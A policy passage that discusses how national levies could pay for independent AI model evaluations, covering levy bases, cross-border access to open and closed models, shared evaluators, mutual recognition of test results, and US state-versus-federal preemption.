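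### What a national levy can reach

A country can charge a foreign developer as a condition of selling there. The EU already collects its DSA supervisory fee from American and Chinese-owned platforms, including those that sued, so this approach carries over to AI fairly well.

Several countries might charge the same AI company a levy. Suppose a developer has worldwide AI revenue of $40 billion, and three governments each impose a levy of 0.1 per cent. If all three use worldwide revenue, the developer owes $120 million. If each counts only local sales, it owes at most $40 million. Britain's gambling regulator had to promise refunds after billing operators for income earned abroad. Local sales are the fairer base, but a company may be able to book them in another country.

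A levy on sales would raise little from a foreign developer that gives its model away. That developer may still be the easiest to examine, because evaluators could download the model and test it without permission. They would still lack the developer's training records and internal test results.

Access to a closed model is harder to secure across borders. A government can forbid sales until the developer cooperates, but a government with a small market has little bargaining power, and local businesses would suffer if the developer withdrew. Anthropic refused to show the British committee the redacted material on grounds of commercial sensitivity, so a committee in Washington might have received the same answer. But the US Congress, unlike the British Parliament, could change the law that governs Anthropic at home.

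Evaluators already work across borders. METR, an American organisation, has piloted risk assessments with five developers, partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and helps the European AI Office with technical work. A national fund could hire foreign specialists, which would help small countries that have few of their own, but governments may be less willing to let foreigners handle a model's weights or findings about dangerous capabilities.

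Countries could share the cost by accepting each other's evaluations. This would suit tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, since the answer hardly depends on where the user lives, but it would suit tests of everyday use less well. Kalkar and colleagues warn against automatically applying a finding to a different country, group of users or purpose. A chatbot that handles a medical question safely in English may not do so in Welsh. A fund could accept foreign results on dangerous capabilities and spend its own money on tests for local languages and services.

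Differences between American states' laws raise similar problems. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers, while California will certify verifiers without requiring developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal draft bill would override some state AI laws. If Illinois created a levy to pay for its audits, Congress could abolish the levy before the fund had built up a reserve.
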